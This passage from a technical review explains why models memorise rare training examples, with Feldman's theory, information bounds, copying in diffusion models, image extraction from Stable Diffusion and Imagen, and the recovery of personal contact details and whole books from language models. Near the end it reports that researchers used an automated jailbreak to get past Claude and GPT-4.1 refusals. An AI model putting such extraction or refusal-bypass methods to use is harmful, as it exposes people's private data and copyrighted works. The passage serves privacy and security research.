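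Feldman calls this property coupling and measures it with a number λ₁ between 0 and 1. The probability that the model's prediction falls in any given set of labels may differ by at most 1 − λ₁ between a singleton and a random new member of its subgroup. The two therefore have identical prediction probabilities when λ₁ is 1, and their predictions may be unrelated when λ₁ is 0. With coupling, the error added by getting a singleton wrong becomes λ₁τ₁.

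A nearest-neighbour model (1-NN) has perfect coupling if the members of each subgroup are closer to one another than to any outsider, because it then gives the whole subgroup the label of its one stored example. Feldman proves that linear classifiers such as SVMs also have strong coupling when there are many features and the subgroups have little in common. A lookup table of photograph fingerprints would have no coupling, since one photograph's fingerprint doesn't help to label another photograph.

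There is no such proof for neural networks. Feldman relies on the finding by Cohen and colleagues that a network's predictions closely match those of k-NN on its own embeddings. That makes coupling plausible, but the match was averaged over all new images and was weaker in networks that had memorised random labels. It is therefore less convincing evidence about odd examples, which are the ones that matter here.

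### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They wanted to know whether individual memorised images improve predictions for individual new ones, so they defined the influence of training image i on test image j as

infl(i, j) = P(right answer for j after training with i) − P(right answer for j after training without i).

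They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, and used these networks to estimate influence in the same way as memorisation scores. They then selected the same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet, but only 35 in MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary much less and have many examples per class. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, almost 9% of the test set, and 774 of these each depended on just one training image, as the theory predicts.

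When Feldman and Zhang removed the 964 training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained, test accuracy fell by 2.46 percentage points. Removing 11,000 random images had a similar effect. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

Part of this benefit is an artefact of how the images were collected. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were different photographs that looked alike.

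The researchers also chose the 964 images because they helped with this particular test set, so removing them shows that some memorised examples are very useful but doesn't show that a typical one is. Of the 50,000 training images, 18,099 had memorisation scores above 0.25, and only about one in twenty of those 18,099 had a detectable effect on a specific test image. A larger test set would probably reveal more that do, but the low share fits the theory, in which a model has to memorise many useless labels to get the useful ones.

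The effect is smaller in at least one language task. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports a similar removal test on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Removing the 30% of training examples with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by about 1.44 percentage points. This may be because there are only two labels and the sentences share much of their vocabulary, so classifying most of them depends less on a close match in the training data.

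#### Training a network to memorise less

Removing examples also removes whatever general information they contain. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept all the data and changed the training instead. They gave each training image an additional random label and trained a small extra layer to predict this label from the image's embedding. The layer could succeed only if the embedding contained details specific to that image. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

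The researchers then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded, and a strong enough penalty reduced the layer's accuracy to chance. With the best setting, the network's accuracy on new ImageNet images rose by about 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even small penalties lowered accuracy.

Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the training data contain too few examples of some kinds of image. This agrees with Feldman, but Becker and colleagues used a different type of network for each dataset, so the data may not fully explain their result. The ImageNet result doesn't refute the long-tail argument, because an embedding can contain details of an image that don't help the network's predictions, and removing those details should not reduce accuracy.

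### When an accurate model must contain whole examples

A label takes only a few bits to store, but Brown and colleagues proved that in some tasks, an accurate model must retain far more information than the labels. In one such task, which they used in their experiment with artificial examples, the model has to identify a string's kind from some fixed bits hidden among noise.

With only one example of a kind, the fixed bits can't be distinguished from the noise. A new string of that kind will match the stored example on every fixed bit and on about half of the others. The only clue to its kind is therefore that it matches this example slightly better overall than it matches examples of other kinds. A model that kept a random tenth of each example would keep only a tenth of the fixed bits, too few to detect among hundreds of chance matches.

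This is a nearest-neighbour problem, and the obvious solution is to store every singleton and look for the closest one. Brown and colleagues proved that any method, including a neural network, that achieves nearly the lowest possible error must retain at least a fixed fraction of the information this solution stores.

#### The information bound

In symbols, their result is

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd).

X is the training data, made up of n examples of d bits each. M is the finished model, and P is a complete description of the kinds and how common they are. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information

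I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Imagine someone who already knows everything about the kinds but has never seen the training data. The mutual information is the amount by which seeing the model reduces that person's uncertainty about the data. Facts about the kinds don't count towards it, because the person knew them already. What counts is information about the particular examples, which in this task means the irrelevant bits. The symbol Ω(nd) means at least some fixed fraction of nd, the size of the whole dataset, however large n and d become.

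Brown and colleagues' other main task is a simple model of text prediction. Each kind has its own reference string of d bits, a training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point, and the model must predict the next bit of a new beginning. The new one may stop anywhere, so any bit of the stored example could turn out to be the answer. For a single kind without noise, a model whose error is within ε of the lowest possible must retain at least

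(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If d is 1,000, the average training example is about 500 bits long. A model that is allowed one percentage point of extra error must still retain about 430 of them.

For the text task, Brown and colleagues also proved that a model with close to the minimum error must contain almost all the information in a large subset of its training examples. They conjecture that the same is true of the cluster task. If the data have a long tail, some of these examples will come from subgroups so rare that the model could have ignored them with almost no increase in error, if there had been a way to identify them.

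#### What the bound leaves open about recovery

Mutual information includes everything that someone with unlimited computing power could work out from the model. By this measure, a file of records encrypted with a short key contains almost as much information about the records as the records themselves, yet nobody without the key can read it. The bound therefore implies that the information is in the model, but not that an attacker could extract it in a reasonable time.

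Brown and colleagues leave open the general question of efficient recovery, but their experiments suggest that such information can be easy to extract. They trained logistic regression and neural networks to high accuracy on the cluster task, then used simple attacks that only queried the models. These recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits on average. Artificial strings favour the attacker, because every bit is independent and the attacker knows the format exactly.

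### How the need for memorisation falls with more data

The bound by Brown and colleagues applies when many kinds have only one example. If there are 500 equally common kinds, a training set of a few thousand examples will probably contain no kind with only one example. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how much an accurate model must retain when it has several examples of the same kind.

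In their tasks, a model has n training examples from one cluster and must tell new members of the cluster from background data. Each example has d features. They measured the information that the model has about all n examples together, again leaving out anything that is true of the cluster in general. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the minimum is:

| Task | Information an accurate model must retain |
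|---|---|
| Cluster of numerical data (Gaussian) | d/n bits |
| Cluster of noisy bit strings | d/n bits for up to about √d examples, and almost none beyond about √d × log d |
| Cluster with a few fixed bits, as in Brown and colleagues | d/4ⁿ bits |

With 10,000 numerical features, a model needs roughly 10,000 bits if it has one example. If it has ten, it needs about 1,000 bits in total, or 100 per example.

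The proof uses the fact that two members of the same cluster resemble each other only weakly. Everything the model contains about a new member has to come from the training examples, and most information about a training example has no bearing on the new one. A strong data processing inequality makes this precise:

I(M; new example) ≤ ρ × I(M; training examples).

With one training example, ρ is about 1/d in the numerical task. The model needs on the order of one bit of information about the new example to classify it reliably, so it needs roughly d bits about the training example. With n examples, ρ rises to about n/d, and the model needs only about d/n bits. The proof also shows that most of this information is specific to the examples rather than to the cluster.

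Simple methods come close to these minimums. In the numerical task, a method can average the n examples, which cancels some of the noise, then keep only about d/n of the features. The need to memorise falls faster in the task with fixed bits because a bit that differs between two examples can't be one of the fixed ones, so each additional example rules out many candidates.

Feldman and colleagues extended the analysis to data made up of many clusters and found that the clusters with the fewest examples contribute the most to the total amount that must be memorised. So as more data is collected, the need to memorise falls first for people from well-represented groups. The minimums are what a carefully designed method could achieve, and a network trained in the usual way may retain much more than accuracy requires.

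### How far the theorems apply to real models

Brown and colleagues assumed that the subgroups are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. They acknowledge that this is a great simplification for language and images. A model trained on many species of finch needs less new information to recognise another finch than it needed to recognise its first bird. In Feldman's model, too, the benefit of memorising a singleton shrinks as the rest of the data predict its label better, and disappears if they determine it completely.

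Brown and colleagues expect a weaker version of their result to hold without independence. They think the essential conditions are that each example mixes useful and irrelevant information and that the training method cannot tell which is which. Links between subgroups can also make memorisation more useful. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine features memorised from different rare examples to handle combinations it has never seen.

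**Pretraining on other data.** Brown and colleagues point out that a training method with a full description of the distribution P could produce the best possible model without looking at the data, and the model would memorise nothing. Developers often pretrain a model on a large general dataset, which supplies part of that description. A hospital that starts with a model pretrained on other people's X-rays should need to retain less about its own patients, though the theorems don't quantify the reduction. The general dataset also has a long tail, so some of the risk may move to the people in it.

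Feldman's theorem can justify memorising a patient's diagnosis if the diagnosis is the label, but not the patient's phone number. This distinction is less clear in a language model, because every token serves as a label for the text before it. Feldman's problem of useful and useless singletons therefore applies to phone numbers too. A number that appears once in the training text might belong to a helpline that many new documents will mention, or to a private person whose number will never appear again.

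Unlike the noise in Brown and colleagues' strings, phone numbers have a recognisable format, so software can remove most of them before training. The model would lose little except the ability to reproduce them. Details with no fixed format are harder to deal with. A patient's job or recent holiday might be irrelevant to a case history, or it might explain the illness.

Large language models can store only a tiny fraction of their training text, which is another reason not to apply the theorems too literally. If all text were like the strings in Brown and colleagues' tasks, these models would almost certainly be far less accurate than they could be. Most passages probably repeat patterns found elsewhere, so the argument for memorisation probably applies only to the minority that don't.

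### Why limits on memorisation cost rare groups most

If rare examples are the ones a model needs to memorise, limiting memorisation should harm predictions most for rare groups. In the two-weight clinic model, for example, the weight for the gene variant depended entirely on one patient's record. If the training method had tightly limited the effect of any single record, that weight would have stayed near zero. That patient's diagnosis would have been better protected, but the model would have predicted that the next person with the variant was healthy. Predictions for the other 99 patients would have been no worse, because their records support one another.

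Feldman calculated the size of this effect for data with ten labels and Zipf-distributed subgroups. In each case, the training method may not give any example a memorisation score above 0.5:

| Subgroups | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

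Suppose a dataset combines 50,000 examples from a majority with 10,000 from an equally varied minority. The minority starts with a much higher error, and the same limit then raises its error by more than twice as much as the majority's. A group's error can also rise more because the group is more varied. If two groups have 50,000 examples each but one has five times as many subgroups, the limit raises the more varied group's error by about twice as much as the other's.

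Experiments with differentially private training agree with this prediction. In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that private training reduced accuracy much more for minority classes than for majority ones (cited in Zhang, Xie and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, 2026). Feldman cites similar results for model compression, which also limits a model's ability to memorise unusual examples.

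Zhang and colleagues analysed how this happens in a small image network. In their model, an image consists of a pattern shared by its whole class and a part that varies from image to image, and a network needs the varying part to classify atypical images. Private training caps the size of each example's gradient, which shrinks the updates through which the network learns the varying part. It also adds random noise to every step, which obscures what is left of those updates. They proved that the resulting error is significantly larger on atypical images than on the data as a whole, and found the same in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The proof covers only a two-layer network under restrictive assumptions, so the experiments are better evidence of what happens in practice.

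Feldman suggests that developers could even out the losses in accuracy by setting looser privacy limits for the groups that lose most. Those groups would get more accurate predictions but weaker privacy. Collecting more examples from them would both improve accuracy and reduce the need for memorisation, but for a rare disease there may be few other patients.

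## Image generators, where perfect training would mean copying the nearest example

Most well-known image generators are diffusion models, which learn by restoring training images that have been covered in noise. A model that reached the lowest possible training loss would restore every training image as well as possible, and it could generate only those images.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

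During training, the computer adds random noise to every pixel of a training image and has the network guess the original. The loss is the squared difference between the guess and the original. The noise level σ, the typical change to a pixel, ranges from barely visible to so strong that nothing of the picture remains. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) call diffusion models "nothing more than image denoisers".

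To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network to get a guess at the clean picture. The guess is blurry at first. The program moves the noisy image part of the way towards it, which lowers the noise level, and runs the network again. A step that halves the noise level moves the image halfway to the guess. After many steps, the noise is gone. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives an embedding of the prompt, which influences every guess.

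### The guess that minimises the loss

Suppose the network receives a noisy image x at noise level σ. Any of the training images x₁, x₂, … could be the original. With a squared-error loss, the best guess is the average of the possible originals, weighted by how likely each one is. Training uses every image equally often, so the likelihood of xᵢ depends only on how easily noise could have turned it into x. For noise that follows a bell curve, this is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two images. The best guess is therefore

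m(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this function the empirical optimal denoiser. This denoiser uses the same Gaussian kernel as the kernel predictors described earlier, but averages whole training images instead of labels.

A one-pixel "image" is enough to show what the formula does. Let the training set be the values 0 and 10, and let the noisy input be 4. At σ = 10, the two terms are exp(−16/200) = 0.923 for the 0 and exp(−36/200) = 0.835 for the 10, so the guess is

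10 × 0.835 / (0.923 + 0.835) = 4.75.

At σ = 1, the terms are exp(−8) and exp(−18). The first is about 22,000 times larger, so the guess is 0.0005, practically the nearest training point. In general, the best guess approaches the average of all the training images when the noise is very strong, and the nearest training image when it is very weak (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026, *Beyond Sample Copying*).

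Here is the whole generation process for this example, starting from 4 and halving the noise at each step:

| Noise level σ | Current value | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| 2.5 | 4.38 | 2.70 |
| 1.25 | 3.54 | 0.00 |
| 0.625 | 1.77 | 0.00 |

From there, the value keeps halving until it reaches 0. Any starting value below 5 ends at 0 and any above 5 ends at 10, so this model can never produce a 3 or a 7.

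The same is true of real images. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a sufficiently powerful and perfectly optimised diffusion model always reproduces its training data exactly. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) describe the end of its generation process as nearest-neighbour retrieval in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*. Such a model would be worse for privacy than a k-NN classifier, because someone with query access would get somebody's record from every query instead of only a label.

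### Why trained models mostly make new images

A diffusion model is useful only because training stops short of this minimum. In the one-pixel example at σ = 1, the best guess jumps from 0.1 to 9.9 as the input rises from 4.54 to 5.46, and the jump is steeper at lower noise levels. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. A network that has learned a gentler slope will give some guesses between 0 and 10, so generation can end at a value not in the training set.

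#### Training time

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long this smooth stage lasts. They trained networks with about 4 million weights on 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. At many points during training, they generated 10,000 faces, checked their quality and counted how many were copies.

They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. If the second nearest is at distance 9, for example, the nearest must be closer than 3. The comparison is needed because a plain image can be close to many others without copying any of them. When Nasr and colleagues applied a strict distance limit to small colour photographs, nearly all the images counted as copies were blue skies and green landscapes. However, the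 ratio test misses a perfect copy of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, because the copy is equally close to both.

The generated faces became good after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs were in the training set. Copying began later, after roughly

300 × (number of training images)

steps. With 1,000 faces, that leaves a period between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps in which the model makes good new faces. With 10,000 faces, copying should not start until about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330 faces, the model starts to copy before its output is any good.

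Larger training sets delay copying, but not simply because each image comes up less often. When Bonnaire and colleagues used every training image in every step, so that all the models had seen each of their images equally often, larger sets still delayed copying by the same proportion. They attribute the delay to the function the network would have to learn in order to copy, which becomes more irregular as images are added and so takes longer to fit.

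The step counts don't carry over to commercial generators. The largest network had 16 million weights, and wider networks reached both stages sooner. Most developers also use a faster training method called Adam. In tests on artificial data, the two stages appeared after far fewer steps with Adam.

#### Model size and network design

If there are too many training images for a network's size, it can't represent the copying function, however long it trains. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight text-to-image model, has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images. If it could store data at the 3.6 bits per weight measured for language models, it would have room for about 20 bits per image, less than a single colour pixel normally takes.

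Buchanan and colleagues tried to predict when a model of limited size switches to copying. They compared the training loss of two idealised models, one built from the true distribution of the data and one built only from as many training examples as it can store. They hypothesised that a real model of that size will copy if the storing model has the lower loss. On artificial data drawn from overlapping clusters, this predicted the switch with very little error, and a version with image-like data behaved similarly. Copying therefore seems to be an ordinary result of minimising the loss.

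A network's design also affects how much it copies. Many image networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits learning general patterns better than comparing the picture with one complete image. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier work in which design features like this limited copying.

The switch can be sharp. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small diffusion models for 100,000 steps on different numbers of CIFAR-10 photographs and generated 500 images from each:

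| Training images | Copies among 500 generated images | Different training images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Training the 1,000-image model three times as long raised its count from 2 to 24, as the work on faces would suggest. The count of zero for the 50,000-image model is weaker evidence than it looks, because Majhi and Bagchi compared the output with only 2,000 of the training images, and 500 samples are too few to reveal rare copies. Nasr and colleagues generated a million images from each of two public diffusion models trained on all 50,000 photographs, and found copies of 232 photographs in one model's output and 301 in the other's.

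#### Where in the process copying happens

Dodson and colleagues traced the copying to medium noise levels. They trained one model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and another on all 50,000. By the ratio test, 92.2% of the first model's images were copies and none of the second's were. They then generated images with one model but switched to the other for part of the process. When they used the 50,000-image model at medium noise levels and the 1,000-image model at all others, the share of copies fell from 92.2% to zero. The opposite swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise levels made almost no difference.

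At high noise, the best guess is close to an average of all the training images, so it reveals little about any one of them. At low noise, the formula points to a single training image, but the network barely learns to follow it. In the one-pixel example at σ = 0.1, nearly all the noisy training inputs lie within 0.3 of either 0 or 10. Training includes virtually no inputs near 4, so the network doesn't have to learn to output 0 there. At medium noise, the training inputs cover more of the space and the best guess already favours one image. In the table for the one-pixel example, the best guess stays near 4.4 until the noise level falls to 2.5, then moves towards 0.

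A very low training loss doesn't always lead to copying. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analysed kernel methods that behave like extremely wide networks, and proved that the loss can approach zero while the generated images are still new. The model fits each training image with a narrow bump in the function it learns, and the generation process never passes through the bumps. But these models can produce only a crude statistical approximation of the data, so the result may not apply to realistic generators.

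### Images that resemble the training data without copying it

A test for copies gives a yes-or-no answer, and several papers from 2026 report effects that it misses. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained pairs of models on two sets of 1,024 faces with no photograph in common, then generated faces from the same starting noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical faces, so their output could not have depended much on which photographs each was trained on. Later the faces became less alike, and each model's output took on features of the nearest faces in its own training set.

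This drift began while the loss on new faces was still falling, so it was already present when that loss reached its lowest point, where developers often stop training. The ratio test flagged fewer than one in 1,000 generated images at any stage. Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that stopping at the lowest loss may not be enough where privacy is critical. They explain that networks first learn the coarse structure of a face, which can be learned from any large set of faces, and then learn fine details, which depend increasingly on the particular photographs.

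Kaiser and Kollmann found a related effect in larger models. The models removed noise from their training images more accurately than from unseen ones, mostly at medium noise levels. The gap grew with longer training and larger models, and shrank with larger training sets. During generation, the models' predictions also moved closer to the training images than to comparable unseen images. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorisation, and leave open whether it reveals anything about a particular person. A slight average shift towards the training set falls far short of recovering a photograph.

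A model can also copy part of an image. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites work that distinguishes copies of a whole picture from local copies, such as one object or a background, and reports that local copies are harder to detect and prevent. A distance computed over all the pixels can be large even when a face in the corner is copied exactly.

Common content seems to be copied first. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that if training stops before a model memorises whole images, the model is biased towards reproducing the most common features in its data. In Feldman's account of classifiers, the examples a model has to memorise are the rare ones. These findings are compatible because a classifier needs a rare example's label, while a generator lowers its loss most by restoring the features that appear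 most often in its data. Both common and unusual pictures may therefore be at risk.

### Images recovered from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

The formula for the best guess shows why prompts and duplicates both make copying more likely. Kaiser and Kollmann point out that when a model receives a condition such as a caption, the formula averages only the training images that match it. If only one image has that caption, the best guess is that image at every noise level.

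A duplicated image counts once for each copy. In the one-pixel example, an input of 4 at σ = 3 gives a guess of 2.5. If the training set contained a hundred copies of the 10, the guess would be 9.7, even though 0 is still closer to the input.

Nasr and colleagues used both effects to extract photographs from Stable Diffusion v1.4:

1. They converted the 160 million training images into embeddings, looked for near-duplicates, and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
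2. They used each caption as a prompt 500 times, which produced 175 million images.
3. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical.
4. They compared the flagged images with the training data.

The third step works without access to the training images. Different starting noise should produce different pictures, so a picture that the model generates repeatedly is probably memorised. To avoid matching pictures that shared only a grey background, the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and scored each pair by its worst-matching tile.

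They found 94 images that met their numerical definition of a copy and identified 13 more by eye. Most were photographs whose main subject was a recognisable person. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, returned an almost exact copy of a portrait from her Wikipedia page. "A photograph of Barack Obama" produced a recognisable likeness, but they didn't count it because it was not close to any one training image, although a likeness can also harm someone.

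The attack recovered only about a hundred images in 175 million attempts, even with the captions most likely to work. Most of those images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Someone whose photograph appeared online once was in much less danger from this attack, but the search was not designed to find such photographs, so we can't conclude from it that they were safe.

In a separate test, the researchers picked out the training images that were least like any others and used their captions as prompts. They tested Stable Diffusion and Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights that was not public. They recovered none of 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion and 3 of 500 from Imagen. Each of the three had appeared in the training data only once. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset. They also recovered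 23 images with Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated prompts. That rate is far higher than Stable Diffusion's, but this may be partly because the top 1,000 prompts are a more extreme selection than the top 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion.

### Earlier comparisons with GANs and classifiers

Nasr and colleagues studied copying under controlled conditions by training 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generating about a million images in total. Across all 16 models, these images included copies of 1,280 different training photographs, or 2.5% of the dataset. The researchers found the copies by searching the training set, which an outsider might not be able to do.

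They also compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion. A GAN's generator learns without receiving any training images, using feedback from a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In a million images from each public model, the five GANs copied 49 to 150 training photographs each, while the two diffusion models copied 232 and 301. The best GAN matched the better diffusion model in image quality but copied half as many photographs.

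GANs and diffusion models often copied the same pictures. One GAN had memorised 361 photographs and the 16 diffusion models together had memorised 1,280, with 244 in common. If the overlap were random, it would have been about 10. Some photographs are therefore more likely to be memorised than others, whichever kind of generator a developer chooses.

As with text, attacks can detect far more training images than they can extract. The likelihood-ratio attack LiRA detected over 70% of a diffusion model's training images at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with less than 20% for the best classifiers trained on the same photographs. Nasr and colleagues suggest that longer training explains part of the difference. An attacker who already has part of a picture can also learn more about the rest. When the researchers hid the left half of an image and had a model fill it in 5,000 times, the best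 attempts were much closer to the original if the model had trained on it.

### Later attacks and newer models

The attack on Stable Diffusion needed captions from the training data, but the method Sharma and Martiniani (2026) describe in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* does not. They start from any image or from pure noise. They then add a controlled amount of noise, remove it with the model, and repeat these two steps up to 10,000 times with no prompt. The picture changes until it reaches one that the model keeps restoring, sometimes for thousands of cycles. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, the pictures that persisted included stock photographs, company logos and furnished rooms from online shops. Reverse image searches found near-identical pictures on the web.

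One of these rooms had a yellow chair that stayed in place while the artwork on the wall kept changing. Online shops had pasted many different pictures into the same photograph of the room, so the model had memorised the template and not any one advert. Sharma and Martiniani also tested how firmly the model had stored an image by starting with a prompt and then removing it. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz stayed for another 1,000 cycles in four of five runs. The prompt "Abbey Road album cover" produced pictures of the right kind but never the actual cover, and they disappeared within a few cycles after the prompt was removed.

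The attacker must control how much noise is added, which is possible with a downloaded model but not usually with an online service. Sharma and Martiniani don't report how many training images the attack can recover in total, so we can't compare it with the hundred recovered earlier.

Some newer generators are autoregressive, meaning they split a picture into tokens and predict them in sequence, much as a language model predicts text. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, extracted 698 training images from one such model with 2.1 billion weights, 36 from a second and 5 from a third, using only 5,000 attempts per model. They extracted no images from the smaller versions they tried.

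These counts are much worse than Stable Diffusion's but not directly comparable, because the attackers started with much more information. They used the training images to choose promising targets, then gave the model the first part of each image and let it complete the rest. The result is good evidence that the missing parts were in the weights, since the same method reproduced no images from outside the training data. It is weaker evidence that a stranger could obtain somebody's photograph. The model from which they extracted only 5 images generates its tokens with a small diffusion component, which Kowalczuk and colleagues think may explain its lower leakage.

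Exact copying has become much rarer in diffusion models as developers have removed duplicates from their training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) therefore studies both exact copies and copied templates in Stable Diffusion v1.4, but only templates in version 2.0. Removing duplicates doesn't necessarily remove templates, since a hundred adverts that show different artwork in the same room may not count as duplicates.

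Better statistics have also changed what counts as a confirmed copy. Majhi and Bagchi took 61 images that a public benchmark lists as memorised by Stable Diffusion v1.4. They measured how closely generated images matched each one and compared the result with the same measurement for control images that the model had not memorised. Their test, set so that at most 5% of its findings were expected to be false, confirmed 36 of the 61. A version that looked for occasional close copies, instead of how close the generated images typically were, confirmed 46, though the unconfirmed images may still be memorised.

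The choice of controls matters as much here as it does for text. When Majhi and Bagchi instead tested whether a generated image was closer to the original picture for its caption than to random pictures, the method wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls. A picture generated from the caption "red car on a beach" will usually look more like the original red car than like a random photograph, even if the model has memorised nothing.

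Fine-tuning may now pose a greater risk than the original training. Many people adapt a public generator to a small collection of images, such as photographs of one person or scans from one clinic. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* cites evidence that adapters memorise more as their rank, the setting that determines their size, increases. Such a collection may hold only a few dozen or a few hundred pictures, and small models trained from scratch on that many copied most of them. An adapted model starts with general knowledge of images, so the same thresholds may not apply, but its fine-tuning collection is far smaller than the dataset whose size protected most of the people in Stable Diffusion's training data.

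## Recovering training text from language models

An attacker needs only the right prompt to extract a memorised passage from a language model. The hard parts are finding that prompt and proving that the output came from the training data.

### How an extraction attack works

Most attacks follow four steps:

1. Prompt the model, often with the opening of a passage that may have been in its training data.
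2. Generate continuations, sometimes many thousands of them.
3. Pick out the outputs most likely to be memorised, for example those to which the model gives an unusually high probability.
4. Check these against the training data or a similar collection of text.

Researchers who have the training data can start from a known passage and skip the third step. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. Researchers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens (about 38 words) of a 100-token passage from the training data, and count a success only if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

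Outsiders can't look up a commercial model's training data, but a long match between its output and an existing text is strong evidence that the model trained on that text, because each extra word multiplies the ways the text could have continued. A short match is much weaker evidence, especially if someone chose the prompt already knowing what they wanted the model to produce. Cooper and colleagues searched for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, and found one even though Brunson made the remark in 2026, long after the model was trained. Running the same test on similar text that the model has never seen guards against mistaking such a match for memorisation.

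Because sampling is random, a passage may appear on one attempt and not on the next. If the chance of getting it on a single attempt is q, the number of attempts needed to get it at least once with probability p is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula from earlier work. With q = 1%, an attacker needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

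### The effects of size, repetition and prompt length

Luo and colleagues recount that in 2021, Carlini and others extracted hundreds of exact training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only queries. Some of these passages contained rare or sensitive information.

In a second paper, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured what makes extraction easier. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. Memorisation grew with the logarithm of the model's size and of the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, so each doubling added a similar amount. Longer prompts that matched the training text also made extraction easier, probably because fewer passages match a longer prompt.

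Nazare and colleagues' own results show the effect of size. They took passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text, that led up to somebody's contact details. They then gave 200 tokens of each passage to three models trained on the Pile and checked whether the model continued with the right email address or phone number:

| Model | Weights | Email addresses recovered, out of 4,695 | Phone numbers recovered, out of 3,000 |
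|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 267 (5.7%) | 138 (4.6%) |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 442 (9.4%) | 256 (8.5%) |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 726 (15.5%) | 495 (16.5%) |

These rates are close to a worst case, because the attacker already had the exact text that came before the contact details. An attacker who knew only a person's name would recover far fewer contact details.

The standard test rarely works on chatbots because developers train them further to answer questions, so they tend to respond to a passage instead of continuing it. In 2023, Nasr and others found prompts that made ChatGPT output training text unrelated to the prompts. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

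### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract much longer texts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and published the results in January 2026, after giving the companies 90 days' notice. They chose 13 books, mostly ones that an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised heavily.

They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. They supplied no other text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known automated attack to get past the refusal. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

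| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim block | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
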